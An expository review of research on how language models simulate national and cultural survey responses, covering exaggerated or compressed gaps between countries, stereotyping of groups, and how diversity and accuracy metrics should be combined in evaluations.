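The country's name alone did better than the full profile, which included education, income and political views. Adding either political or socioeconomic details to the name also lowered the correlation slightly. Relying on the name may make sense if it is the most informative fact about a person, but a model that weighed every fact properly wouldn't get worse when the prompt included more of them.

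The details didn't help predict individuals' answers either. Within a country, the simulated answers correlated with the real ones at about 0.03, while a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. When Wang repeated the simulation, 95% of the variation that Qwen produced within countries was random.

The name put countries in roughly the right order but much too close together, with a gap ratio of 0.22. The calibration slope is therefore about 0.52/0.22, or 2.4, so the best correction would more than double Qwen's differences. This figure is rough because it combines two medians, but it is very different from GPT-5's slope of about 0.55 on everyday norms, where the best correction would shrink the differences further.

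Wang also assigned every respondent a wrong country. On the 29 questions with scales that run in the usual direction, the full profile produced a median correlation of 0.56 with the right country's name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The particular name therefore matters, since a wrong name gave a lower correlation than no name.

But answers given under the wrong country's name matched that country hardly any better than the real one. If the name simply overrode everything else, a Bulgarian relabeled as a Finn would have given Finnish answers. One reason may be that the rest of the profile still hints at the real country, which a simple classifier could identify 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

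On 11 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Ten of the 11 questions had reversed scales, on which a low number means strong agreement or good health, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang described the two ends of the scale in words, the median correlation on a set of 22 questions rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. Qwen had apparently associated the right attitudes with each country but reversed the scale. A reversed gap between two countries can therefore come from the answer format rather than from wrong associations.

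Even so, Qwen was less accurate than simply averaging existing survey results from neighboring countries. The averages had a median correlation of 0.55 and a typical error of 6% of the scale, while Qwen with the full profile had a median correlation of 0.44 and a typical error of 18%.

### Knowledge or reputation

Matching national averages doesn't show that a model has learned people's attitudes. Suppose Finns trust their police more than Bulgarians do, and also have a reputation for trusting them. A model that had learned only the reputation would rank Finland higher, just like one that had learned the attitudes. The wrong-name test can't distinguish these models either, because a wrong name would make both models' answers less accurate.

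Wang suggests that Qwen's successes reflect countries' reputations. Qwen did best on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80, and people write a great deal about how much different countries trust their institutions. It did badly on people's own health, income and sense of safety after dark, which countries are less known for. But on the health, income and safety questions where Qwen ranked countries backwards, the answer scales were also reversed, so this pattern is weak evidence about what Qwen had learned.

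Research on demographic groups gives some more support to the explanation that models draw on a country's reputation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that when models answered as members of particular groups, their answers were closer to what outsiders expect of a group than to what its members say. The same could be true of nationalities, although the distinction between a country's reputation and what its people say is less sharp than it sounds, because published survey results are part of what people write about a country.

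GPT-4 estimated that people in conservative countries tolerate dishonesty more than people in liberal ones do, which the survey results don't support. A model that had learned those results wouldn't make this mistake, but one that inferred them from a country's general image might. A stronger test would use pairs of countries such as Canada and the United States, whose stereotypes differ far more than their people's descriptions of themselves do.

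### The representativeness heuristic

People often judge how common a trait is in a group by how much it sets the group apart. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the representativeness heuristic. For example, only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but less than 2% of the world's population does, so red hair seems more common among the Irish than it is.

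Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether something similar happens when models describe American political parties. They used a formal version of the idea that Pedro Bordalo and his coauthors published in 2016. It measures how representative a trait *a* is of group *G*, compared with group *H*, by the ratio

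P(*a* | *G*) / P(*a* | *H*).

This ratio is more than 5 for red hair, even though only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair. So a group's most representative trait can be uncommon within the group.

The effect on a group's average depends on a number γ (gamma):

judged average of *G* = (1 + γ) × real average of *G* − γ × real average of *H*.

If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale, Democrats average 3 and γ is 0.5, the judged Republican average is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6. Applying the same formula to Democrats gives 2, so the gap doubles from 2 points to 4. In general, if γ is the same for both groups, the gap ratio is 1 + 2γ. A positive γ exaggerates real differences but never reverses them or creates one where none exists.

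Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on topics such as health insurance, abortion and defense spending. Survey respondents had placed themselves and the two parties on each scale. The researchers asked six models to place the parties 20 times, and gave the models a moral questionnaire that 919 people had answered. The table gives the average γ.

| | Political questions | Moral questions |
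|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| People | 0.44 | |

On the political questions, every model exaggerated more than people did. If the human figure applied equally to both parties, it would imply a gap ratio of about 1.9, close to the 1.84 that Graham, Nosek and Haidt's data give for people's judgments of liberals' and conservatives' morals. GPT-4 placed Republicans about half a point too far right on average, but Democrats about one and a half points too far left. Changing the temperature hardly affected either error, so randomness wasn't the cause.

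Some of the apparent exaggeration could come from the comparison. A party's official position may be more extreme than its average supporter's. The survey data also span several decades, while the models may have described the parties as they are now. But people who placed the same parties on the same scales gave less extreme estimates than the models did, although the age of the data could explain part of that difference.

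It is harder to establish that the representativeness heuristic is responsible. Jeoung and colleagues took the two answers most distinctive of Republicans and calculated how many times as common these were among Republicans as among Democrats. They then divided each model's error by this ratio minus 1, and took a positive result as a sign of the heuristic. But the ratio can't be below 1, so the result is positive whenever a model places Republicans too far right or Democrats too far left, whatever the reason.

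Two of the topics provide a better test of the theory, which predicts more exaggeration when a group's most distinctive answer is far from its most common one. The most distinctive Republican answer was 6 on both the liberal–conservative scale and defense spending. The most common Republican answer was also 6 on the liberal–conservative scale, but it was 4 on defense spending. GPT-4 placed Republicans 0.89 points too high on the first topic and 1.36 points too high on the second, and the three other models in the comparison also overestimated more on defense spending. This fits the theory, but with only two topics, something else about defense spending could explain the difference.

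### Do warnings about stereotypes help?

People sometimes correct their judgments when they learn that they are relying on a heuristic, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. They explained the heuristic before asking the question, asked the model to give reasons, or showed the model its first answer with the explanation and asked it to revise. They measured the results with a score called κ (kappa). To calculate it, they divided how often a model gave each answer for Republicans by how often it gave that answer for Democrats. They then took the answer with the largest ratio and divided that ratio by the share of real Republicans who gave the answer. The table gives κ for the political questions.

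| Model | Original prompt | Heuristic explained | Reasons requested | Answer revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |

All three changes greatly lowered the score for the four models that started high, but made little difference for Qwen and sometimes raised the score for Llama 3. On the moral questions, asking for a revision gave the lowest score for four of the six models.

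A lower κ doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between the parties. Suppose a model gives the same answer for Republicans all 20 times and a different answer for Democrats all 20 times. With Jeoung and colleagues' adjustment to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio is 21 whether the two answers are 3 and 4 or 1 and 7. Asking for reasons could lower κ just by making the answers more varied. The prompts clearly changed the answers, but we would need the average placements under each prompt to judge whether they reduced the exaggeration.

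The heuristic also doesn't fully explain the results for countries. Most cultural prompts name only one country, so the comparison group is unclear. If the comparison is with a Western default, the heuristic might explain why JEV nearly tripled the gap between Hofstede's indulgence scores for Saudis and Americans. It can't explain why models compressed differences in everyday norms across 90 societies, or why they sometimes reverse a difference.

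*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how people and models interpret arbitrary stimuli, gives another reason for doubt. When people considered how another group would see something, they exaggerated real differences between groups. Models given the same task produced stereotypes that were not based on the real differences. The formula with γ describes the human pattern, but not the models'.

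### Group averages in place of individuals

A model can also adapt to a culture by giving everyone in a group similar answers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They gave seven models the age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent of each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. They then checked whether the model's answers to 55 questions were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were.

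The table shows the share of people for whom this was true. It also shows the models' spread within groups and gaps between groups, each as a multiple of the real figure. For the last column, the researchers replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments in which the simulated user mentioned the same kinds of facts.

| Model | Closer to the group | Spread within groups | Gap between groups | Gap after a conversation |
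|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83% | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 0.57 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| QwQ 32B | 67% | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In five of the seven models (all except Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), the pull toward the group was stronger than chance for all six traits. Zhong and colleagues tested this by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the pull was stronger in the larger model.

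Zhong and colleagues treat anything above 50% as stereotyping, because a randomly chosen member of the group would score 50% in the model's place. This standard is strict, since a model given only a person's group would predict best by giving the group's typical answers, and would then score close to 100%. A high score is therefore a problem for simulating individuals, but it doesn't mean that the model is wrong about the group.

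The gaps between groups are better evidence of exaggeration. Five models put the groups too far apart, though Llama 3.1 70B did so only slightly. GPT-5.1 put them slightly too close together, but its answers varied so little within each group that the gap, measured in standard deviations, was still about 1.7 times the real one. The groups were age groups, occupations and continents, so the results don't show how the models would treat two countries.

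Conversations reduced the gaps for all seven models and weakened the pull toward the group. Zhong and colleagues see this as a partial recovery of individuality, but the answers mostly didn't match the individual any better. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with each person's real answers was 0.58 with no information about the person and 0.61 with a profile, but 0.54 after a career conversation and 0.57 after one about investments.

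### Thin text and a pull toward a default

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how training can distort a model's portrayal of a group. The training data may include little text that represents the group's culture. Filters meant to select high-quality text can make this worse by favoring outsiders' misinformed accounts over those of the group's own members. Post-training can then reduce what remains to a one-dimensional portrayal.

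A simple formula shows how a default compresses differences between countries. If a model starts from the same default for every country and moves a fraction λ (lambda) of the way to the real answer, then

simulated answer = default + λ × (real answer − default).

When we subtract one country's answer from another's, the default cancels out and the gap ratio is λ. On the divorce question, Swedes average 8.4 and Nigerians 2.7. If the default is 7 and λ is 0.6, the model would answer about 7.8 for Sweden and 4.4 for Nigeria. The gap shrinks from 5.7 to 3.4, and the error is 1.7 points for Nigeria but only 0.6 for Sweden. A Western default can therefore explain both the compression and the larger errors for non-Western countries.

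A well-calibrated model that had seen little text about a country would also keep its answer near the average, but its calibration slope would be 1. Qwen's slope on the European Social Survey was 2.4. A slope well above 1 means that the model distinguishes countries better than its small differences suggest, as we would expect from a pull toward a default. GPT-5's slope of 0.55 on everyday norms fits limited or one-sided text better, because many of its differences were wrong as well as small.

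The default may include more than values. Qwen's answers were too high on average for all 30 European countries, by between 0.36 points for Finland and 1.40 for Bulgaria. The questions ranged from trust in politicians to health, and their scales ran in both directions, so some of this error probably came from a tendency to choose high numbers.

The default also doesn't simply reflect where a company is based. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. On a moral questionnaire, naming a country moved models more easily toward people from the model's own country of origin, but on the World Values Survey, it worked better on average for the other country.

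Ziaei provides some evidence that training affects the simulated answers for some countries more than others. On a measure of how much spread the answers retained, the United Kingdom scored 0.87 and the Netherlands 0.70, but Ethiopia scored 0.16 and Nigeria 0.11. The comparison used six questions, and all the prompts were in English.

### Describing values instead of naming a country

If a model's associations with a country's name are the problem, replacing the name with better information should help. The value descriptions that Abels and colleagues wrote from real people's survey answers test this. The researchers tried them on 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, with 35 questions that they hadn't used to write the descriptions.

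The improvement was largest for countries that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana, which greatly narrowed the accuracy gap between them and better-represented countries like the United Kingdom. The models had evidently learned something about which values go together that applies in Ghana too, even though they were worse at predicting which values Ghanaians hold. Larger models tended to do better with value descriptions, but showed no clear improvement when given only a country's name. Changing the general instructions that accompanied a country's name made only a modest difference, even when they warned against stereotypes.

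The descriptions worked worse when their wording didn't guard against broader conclusions, such as the assumption that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything else. A model can apparently infer a person's other views from a single value, much as it does from a country's name.

A small experiment by Zhong and colleagues provides similar evidence. They added statements about people's own values, such as "this user strongly values family," to the demographic profiles in GPT-5.1's prompts. Information about an individual should move the answers away from the group's average, but the share of people whose simulated answers were closer to the group rose from 81% to 93%. They tested only one model and kept the demographic profile in the prompt, so this result doesn't contradict the better national averages that Abels and colleagues found.

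Value descriptions also left the answers much too uniform. Raising the temperature spreads them out but pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. For example, if a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, doubling the temperature lowers the average from 2.6 to 2.3. Doing this for every country could shrink the gaps between their averages.

Abels and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the probabilities in two ways at once. For an answer with value *r* and original probability *p*, the new probability is proportional to

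*p*^(1/*T*) × *e*^(β*r*).

The temperature *T* controls the spread of the answers. The second factor favors higher or lower answers, and the researchers chose β to keep the average the same. They set *T* for each question using the other questions. The resulting distributions were much closer to people's, but any error in the gap between two countries remained because the averages didn't change.

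### Training on survey answers

Training a model on survey answers tests whether missing or one-sided text is part of the problem. *PLURAL* (2026) tried this and compared the model with five countries' profiles in GLOBE, a separate international study of culture. Training reduced the error by an average of 18%, ranging from 16% for Japan to 28% for India. An alternative that used invented personas instead of real survey answers reduced it by an average of 7%. Real data therefore helped, even on a different questionnaire, but most of the error remained.

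Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, went further and removed the country's name from the prompt entirely. They trained a small add-on module for each country, and others for each age group, religion, level of education and so on. Each module slightly changes the model's internal weights. To simulate a particular person, the researchers combine the modules that match the person's traits:

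total change = sum of (weight for the type of trait × module for the trait).

First, they trained a separate module on randomly chosen answers, so that it would learn the format of a survey but not anyone's opinions. They then trained the demographic modules together on real answers. The table compares the result with an ordinary demographic prompt on the World Values Survey. The distance is how far simulated answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real distribution, as a share of the scale's length.

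| Model | Correct answers, prompt | Correct answers, modules | Distance, prompt | Distance, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 48% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 40% | 49% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 39% | 48% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The modules improved both measures, but the gain in correct answers didn't require a separate module for each trait. A single module trained on everyone's answers was right 47% to 48% of the time, though its distance was 0.29 to 0.32, worse than with an ordinary prompt. The separate modules mainly helped by making the range of opinion more realistic. They also worked almost as well for combinations of traits missing from the training data.

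Adding the modules together assumes that each trait has a similar effect everywhere. Being religious would then shift someone's views on divorce in much the same way in Sweden as in Nigeria, which may not be true. The method also can't supply a module for a country without survey data, which is where researchers most need a substitute for a survey. The distance measures closeness to one population at a time, so it doesn't show whether the gaps between countries became more accurate.

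## Should evaluations reward larger cultural differences?

Evaluations should reward cultural differences that match real ones, and larger differences only when they improve the match. When a model has little information about how countries differ, making its predicted differences realistic in size produces more error than predicting no differences. Scores that measure only diversity are still useful for detecting a model that gives everyone the same answer, and for tasks such as brainstorming, where people want a wide range of ideas.

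### The fear of a single set of values

Researchers measure diversity mainly because they worry that a few widely used models will spread one set of values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) calls this "value homogenization" and describes the concern that models reinforce dominant norms and marginalize other value systems. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) quotes a French Senate report, which warns that the dominance of "Anglo-Saxon" companies in AI "risks strongly accentuating the cultural hegemony of the United States". *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that homogenization harms everyone, not only minorities, because many small losses of variety gradually weaken people's influence over their own culture.

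Some of this narrowing shows up in ordinary use. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked models in English to name people in various professions, such as singers to listen to, and most of the people named were American.

An evaluation that tries to counter this can reward the largest possible differences, differences as large as those among people, or differences that match those among people in both size and direction. On the divorce question, the real averages are 8.4 for Sweden and 2.7 for Nigeria. A model that answers 1 for Sweden and 10 for Nigeria would get the top score on the first kind of evaluation, and one that answers 2.7 for Sweden and 8.4 for Nigeria would get it on the second. Both models reverse the countries, but only the third kind of evaluation would penalize them for that.

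### Scores that reward more difference

Many diversity scores use entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the available options. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers that go to option *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Shannon entropy, *H*, is zero when all the answers are the same. It reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when all *n* options are equally common (*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, 2025). Dividing *H* by ln *n* gives a score from 0 to 1.

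Wang and colleagues used normalized entropy to study contested social norms, such as whether it is acceptable to live with a roommate of the opposite sex. They asked each question three times, either in three English wordings or once each in English, Chinese and Japanese. In the most detailed version, each prompt also gave the model a name, birthplace and favorite food from the matching culture. Using three languages with these details raised the entropy of agree/disagree answers from 0.08 to 0.25 for GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B.

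More diversity was probably an improvement. The researchers used only statements that between 25% and 75% of human annotators agreed with, so three annotators chosen at random would have an average diversity score between about 0.52 and 0.69. By that standard, even Llama's answers weren't too diverse.

But the score doesn't measure whether the answers given in Chinese resemble those of Chinese people, and Wang and colleagues say they weren't trying to recreate a particular culture. Invented answers can also raise the score, because an invented Chinese singer adds as much to the entropy of nationalities as a real one. When they gave the model a Chinese-speaking role but asked in English, annotators could find only 77 of 105 Chinese names in the right profession. When they asked in Chinese, annotators could find 92.

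Maximizing entropy is also a poor way to describe a population. In the 2017–18 data, 79% of Swedes and 5% of Nigerians found divorce justifiable, which gives normalized entropies of 0.74 for Sweden and 0.29 for Nigeria. A model that maximized the entropy of each country's answers would show both populations as evenly split, with no difference between them.

*WorldView-Bench* (2025) measures the entropy of the cultural perspectives that a model's answers refer to, and treats a higher score as better balanced. The score is highest when every perspective gets the same share of the references. An equal split might suit a question about how people celebrate weddings, but not one about the wedding customs of a single country.

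Other diversity scores count distinct items. For *MAKIEVAL* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues had models write 500 short texts per prompt, for example about a person from a named country having dinner, and counted the different foods. A model that named the same dish every time would score 1. They matched each item to an entry in Wikidata, a public database, which should exclude most made-up items. They also reported what share of the items came from the country in the prompt. A model that named mostly Italian dishes for a Japanese dinner could score well on diversity but would score badly on this measure.

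### Scores with a human reference

Evaluations avoid rewarding ever-larger differences when they compare a model's diversity with that of real people. Cultural Divergence Preservation makes this comparison for whole distributions of answers, and *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) makes it for pairs of individuals. Zhang, Xu and Zhang had six small models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries, before and after training the models on other people's survey answers.

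For two answers *a* and *b* to a question with *n* ordered options, the similarity is

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*n* − 1).

If the options have no order, the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The researchers use this to calculate two scores, both multiplied by 100:

- Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer as a person and that person's real answer.
- Diversity is the average of 1 minus the similarity between the model's answers as two people from different countries.

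Training raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but greatly reduced the variety of the answers. The table gives the range across the six models.

| | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |

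On one question, 54% of people said they somewhat trusted people of another nationality. Nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" for everyone. "Somewhat" would have been closer to people's answers on average, though Zhang and colleagues interpret the models' answers as defaulting to a safe middle option.

The loss of variety can also make a model worse for particular groups. For the group of Nigerians that the models matched least well, training on all the countries lowered Qwen 2.5's alignment from 51.5 to 37.6. The same training lowered alignment for this group in three of the six models, and training without the United States and Australia lowered it in all six.

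These results are better evidence of reduced spread among simulated people than of compressed gaps between countries, because the diversity score combines the two. Suppose two countries each split evenly between yes and no on a question. The diversity score would be 50 even though the countries don't differ. Most variation in values lies within countries, so much of the human score of 37.9 probably reflects ordinary disagreement between individuals.

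Zhang and colleagues warn that more diversity doesn't necessarily mean more realism. On a question with four ordered options, two random answers are on average 1.25 steps apart out of a possible 3, which their formula converts to a diversity score of 42 out of 100. On a yes-or-no question, random answers score 50. Almost all of the training examples come from questions with two to four options, so a model that answered similar questions at random would probably score as more diverse than people.

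A caricature could score even higher. If everyone in seven of the 14 countries chose one end of the scale and everyone in the other seven chose the opposite end, 49 of the 91 country pairs would differ completely, and the score would be 54.

This problem may also appear in the models' results. Among the six untrained models, those with more diverse answers matched people less well, with a correlation of −0.91 between diversity and alignment. We would expect this if much of the extra variety were noise, though six models are too few to be confident.

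### The cost of differences in the wrong places

Larger differences can make estimates worse, as the formula for relative error shows. When the overall average is right, the method that *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) uses to divide squared error gives one part for the wrong spread and one for the imperfect correlation:

(*k* − 1)² + 2*k*(1 − *r*) = 1 + *k*² − 2*kr*.

Larger differences add *k*² to the error whether or not they are correct, and reduce it by 2*kr*, which depends on how well they match the real differences.

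| Correlation | No differences (*k* = 0) | *k* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.5 | Human-sized differences (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Leading models achieve a correlation of about 0.3 on everyday norms. At that correlation, a model that reports human-sized differences is less accurate than one that reports none. If the real averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model's typical error is 2.0 points when it reports no differences, 1.9 when its differences are 0.3 times human size (*k* = 0.3), and 2.4 when they are human-sized (*k* = 1). Reporting human-sized differences is more accurate than reporting none only when the correlation is above 0.5.

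When Eriksson and colleagues switched from English to local languages, every model's estimates varied more between societies. Their experiment shows how a diversity target could mislead. The next table applies the formula to the experiment's average gap ratios and correlations, so the errors in it are approximate.

| Model | Relative error, English | Relative error, local language |
|---|---|---|
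| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.84 |

A score that rewarded larger differences, up to the human level, would favor local languages for all four models and rank Claude first, with a gap ratio of 0.82. But local languages reduced the error only for GPT-5 and Gemini, and Claude's error became the highest of the four.

Simulating group differences at their real size can still be useful, for example to test whether a planned survey has enough respondents to detect differences between countries.

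### When range is the aim

Diversity scores are good at detecting collapse, and a very low score is strong evidence that something is wrong. After training, one version of Gemma 2 had a diversity score of 0.5, so it was giving almost the same answers for everyone. Researchers can notice this without any human data, which makes the score useful for countries that have no surveys. However, a high score is only weak evidence that the answers are realistic.

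Some tasks also call for range as such. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Asked whether divorce is justifiable, the model would explain several religious and secular views.
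- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully taking on a requested perspective. A model asked to answer as a Nigerian Catholic would give the view of a Nigerian Catholic.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If 5% of Nigerians find divorce justifiable, about 5% of the model's answers for Nigeria would say so.

Only Overton pluralism aims mainly for a range of views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classes cultural alignment as steerable pluralism, which requires a model to give the right perspective for each country. A simulated population needs distributional pluralism, so it must have the right amount of disagreement as well as the right averages.

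Even for Overton pluralism, raw diversity isn't the best measure. Sorensen and colleagues suggest comparing a response with a list of reasonable answers. If there are five reasonable views and a response presents four of them plus one unreasonable view, it covers 80% of the reasonable views, and 80% of the views it presents are reasonable. An entropy score could reward the unreasonable view for adding variety. The score would also be highest when every view got equal space, which can create a false balance between well-supported and poorly supported views. One remedy Sorensen and colleagues propose is to state how much support each view has.

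Developers can train for this kind of range directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of separate models for different communities.

Training a model to match a population's answers can weaken its other abilities. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model, with one billion parameters, to match how often Americans chose each answer to political questions. On new questions from the same survey, its average distance from the real distribution was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model over the whole dataset. A model like this might help forecast a vote. But when Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its creative ability,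 so training a model to match a population better could make it worse for brainstorming. Jo tested only this one model, and larger models may not have this problem.

An evaluation also has to specify whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the kind of pluralism from the people whose judgments define success, who could be a whole population, a country or a smaller group. It identifies Overton pluralism within particular groups as a research opportunity. For culture, this would mean asking a model to describe the several views Nigerians hold about divorce, which could be less likely to produce a caricature than asking for a single Nigerian answer.

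### Should models copy a group's values?

Accurately reproducing a population's values can mean reproducing harmful ones. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. It also reports that fewer than half of World Values Survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan argue that a system that encodes every group's typical views offers users a selection of biases.

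Some of the evidence is weaker. For example, 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. That is a belief about how things work, and people who hold it may strongly disapprove of bribery.

Kazeev and Phan propose that every model should meet minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the local culture prefers. Beyond these standards, they support adapting to culture, for instance by following local conventions or giving career advice that takes account of how much people rely on their families. They acknowledge that critics consider the standards themselves a product of Western thought, but reply that each has a test other than popularity, such as whether a claim is true or a plan works.

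Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, provide some evidence that representing more cultures risks producing more answers that violate human rights. They gave five models, all now old, questions from the World Values Survey. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less aligned with those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, were 2% to 4% more likely to give such answers, especially on gender and equality. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is.

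This is limited evidence against accurate cultural prompting. The prompts named no country, so the answers were the models' defaults rather than estimates of anyone's views. The five models may also differ in many ways other than how Western their answers are, so the comparison doesn't show that greater cultural variety caused the violations.

The best reply to the objection is that describing a value isn't the same as endorsing it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly distinguishes evaluations that describe how models reflect existing values from those that prescribe what the values should be. Someone trying to reduce bribery in Iraq needs to know how many Iraqis consider it acceptable. A model that understated the number would be less useful and would fail Kazeev and Phan's own standard of factual accuracy. Their objection to reproducing "the precise frequency of misogyny" in a population's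 preferences makes sense for an assistant's advice, but a simulated survey that left out misogyny would mislead its users.

The reply doesn't justify everything a culturally adapted model might do. An assistant that advises a father to hit his child because most local parents approve is no longer just describing their views. Role-play is a harder case because a researcher who averages the answers of a thousand simulated parents is using them as a description, but someone chatting with one of those parents could take its opinions as advice.

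Evaluators should therefore test separately whether a model describes a group correctly and whether its advice is acceptable. If they combined the two in one score, a model could raise its score by making the group's views look better than they are.

### What to report together

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point, although it studied differences between individuals, not countries. It simulated respondents to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation, then checked how 12 characteristics, such as age and education, were related to respondents' ability to tell true claims from false ones. It reported how many relationships had the right direction, how large they were compared with the real ones, and a combined measure, the concordance correlation.

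| Prompt, one claim at a time | Right direction | Size relative to reality | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the person only | 10 of 12 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Description plus answers from five real people | 11 of 12 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The second prompt got more directions right and came closer to the correct average size, but it had lower concordance. A reader who saw only the combined measure would not know that the first prompt exaggerated the relationships by about half.

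Concordance can also reward exaggeration when a model knows little. If the real and simulated averages match, its formula simplifies to

2*rk* / (1 + *k*²).

When the correlation is 0.3, concordance rises from 0.17 at *k* = 0.3 to 0.30 at *k* = 1, even though the relative error also rises, from 0.91 to 1.40. Concordance measures error relative to the combined spread of the real and simulated values, so a model with larger differences can make larger errors and still get the same score.

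The next table compares four invented models. The share of directions is the fraction of country pairs that a model puts in the right order, assuming the real and simulated averages follow bell curves.

| Model | Gap ratio | Correlation | Directions right | Calibration slope | Concordance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random differences | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
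| Weak knowledge, human-sized differences | 1.0 | 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Weak knowledge, cautious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Good knowledge, too cautious | 0.4 | 0.8 | 80% | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

If an evaluation rewarded only matching the size of human differences, the top two models would rank highest despite having the largest errors. Ranking by calibration slope alone would put the cautious model with weak knowledge above the one with much stronger knowledge. Correlation alone can't separate the two models with weak knowledge, and relative error alone doesn't show that the last model could improve a great deal if its differences were doubled.

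A sound scorecard would therefore report the gap ratio, correlation, calibration slope and relative error together, along with the share of directions right for gaps large enough to measure reliably. It should also include:

- the average error for each country, with its sign, since a model can get every gap right while judging all the countries too favorably
- the spread of answers within each country compared with the real spread, and the explained share, to detect caricature
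- separate results for different topics and groups, because Choi and colleagues found that even their best method worked less well for some demographic groups
- the results of simple alternatives, such as giving every country the same average or copying its neighbors' survey results

Relative error is the safest single number for ranking models' estimates of national averages, because a model can't improve it by adding differences that aren't real. For simulated populations, no single number is enough, because a model can come close to each country's distribution of answers while erasing most of the difference between countries.
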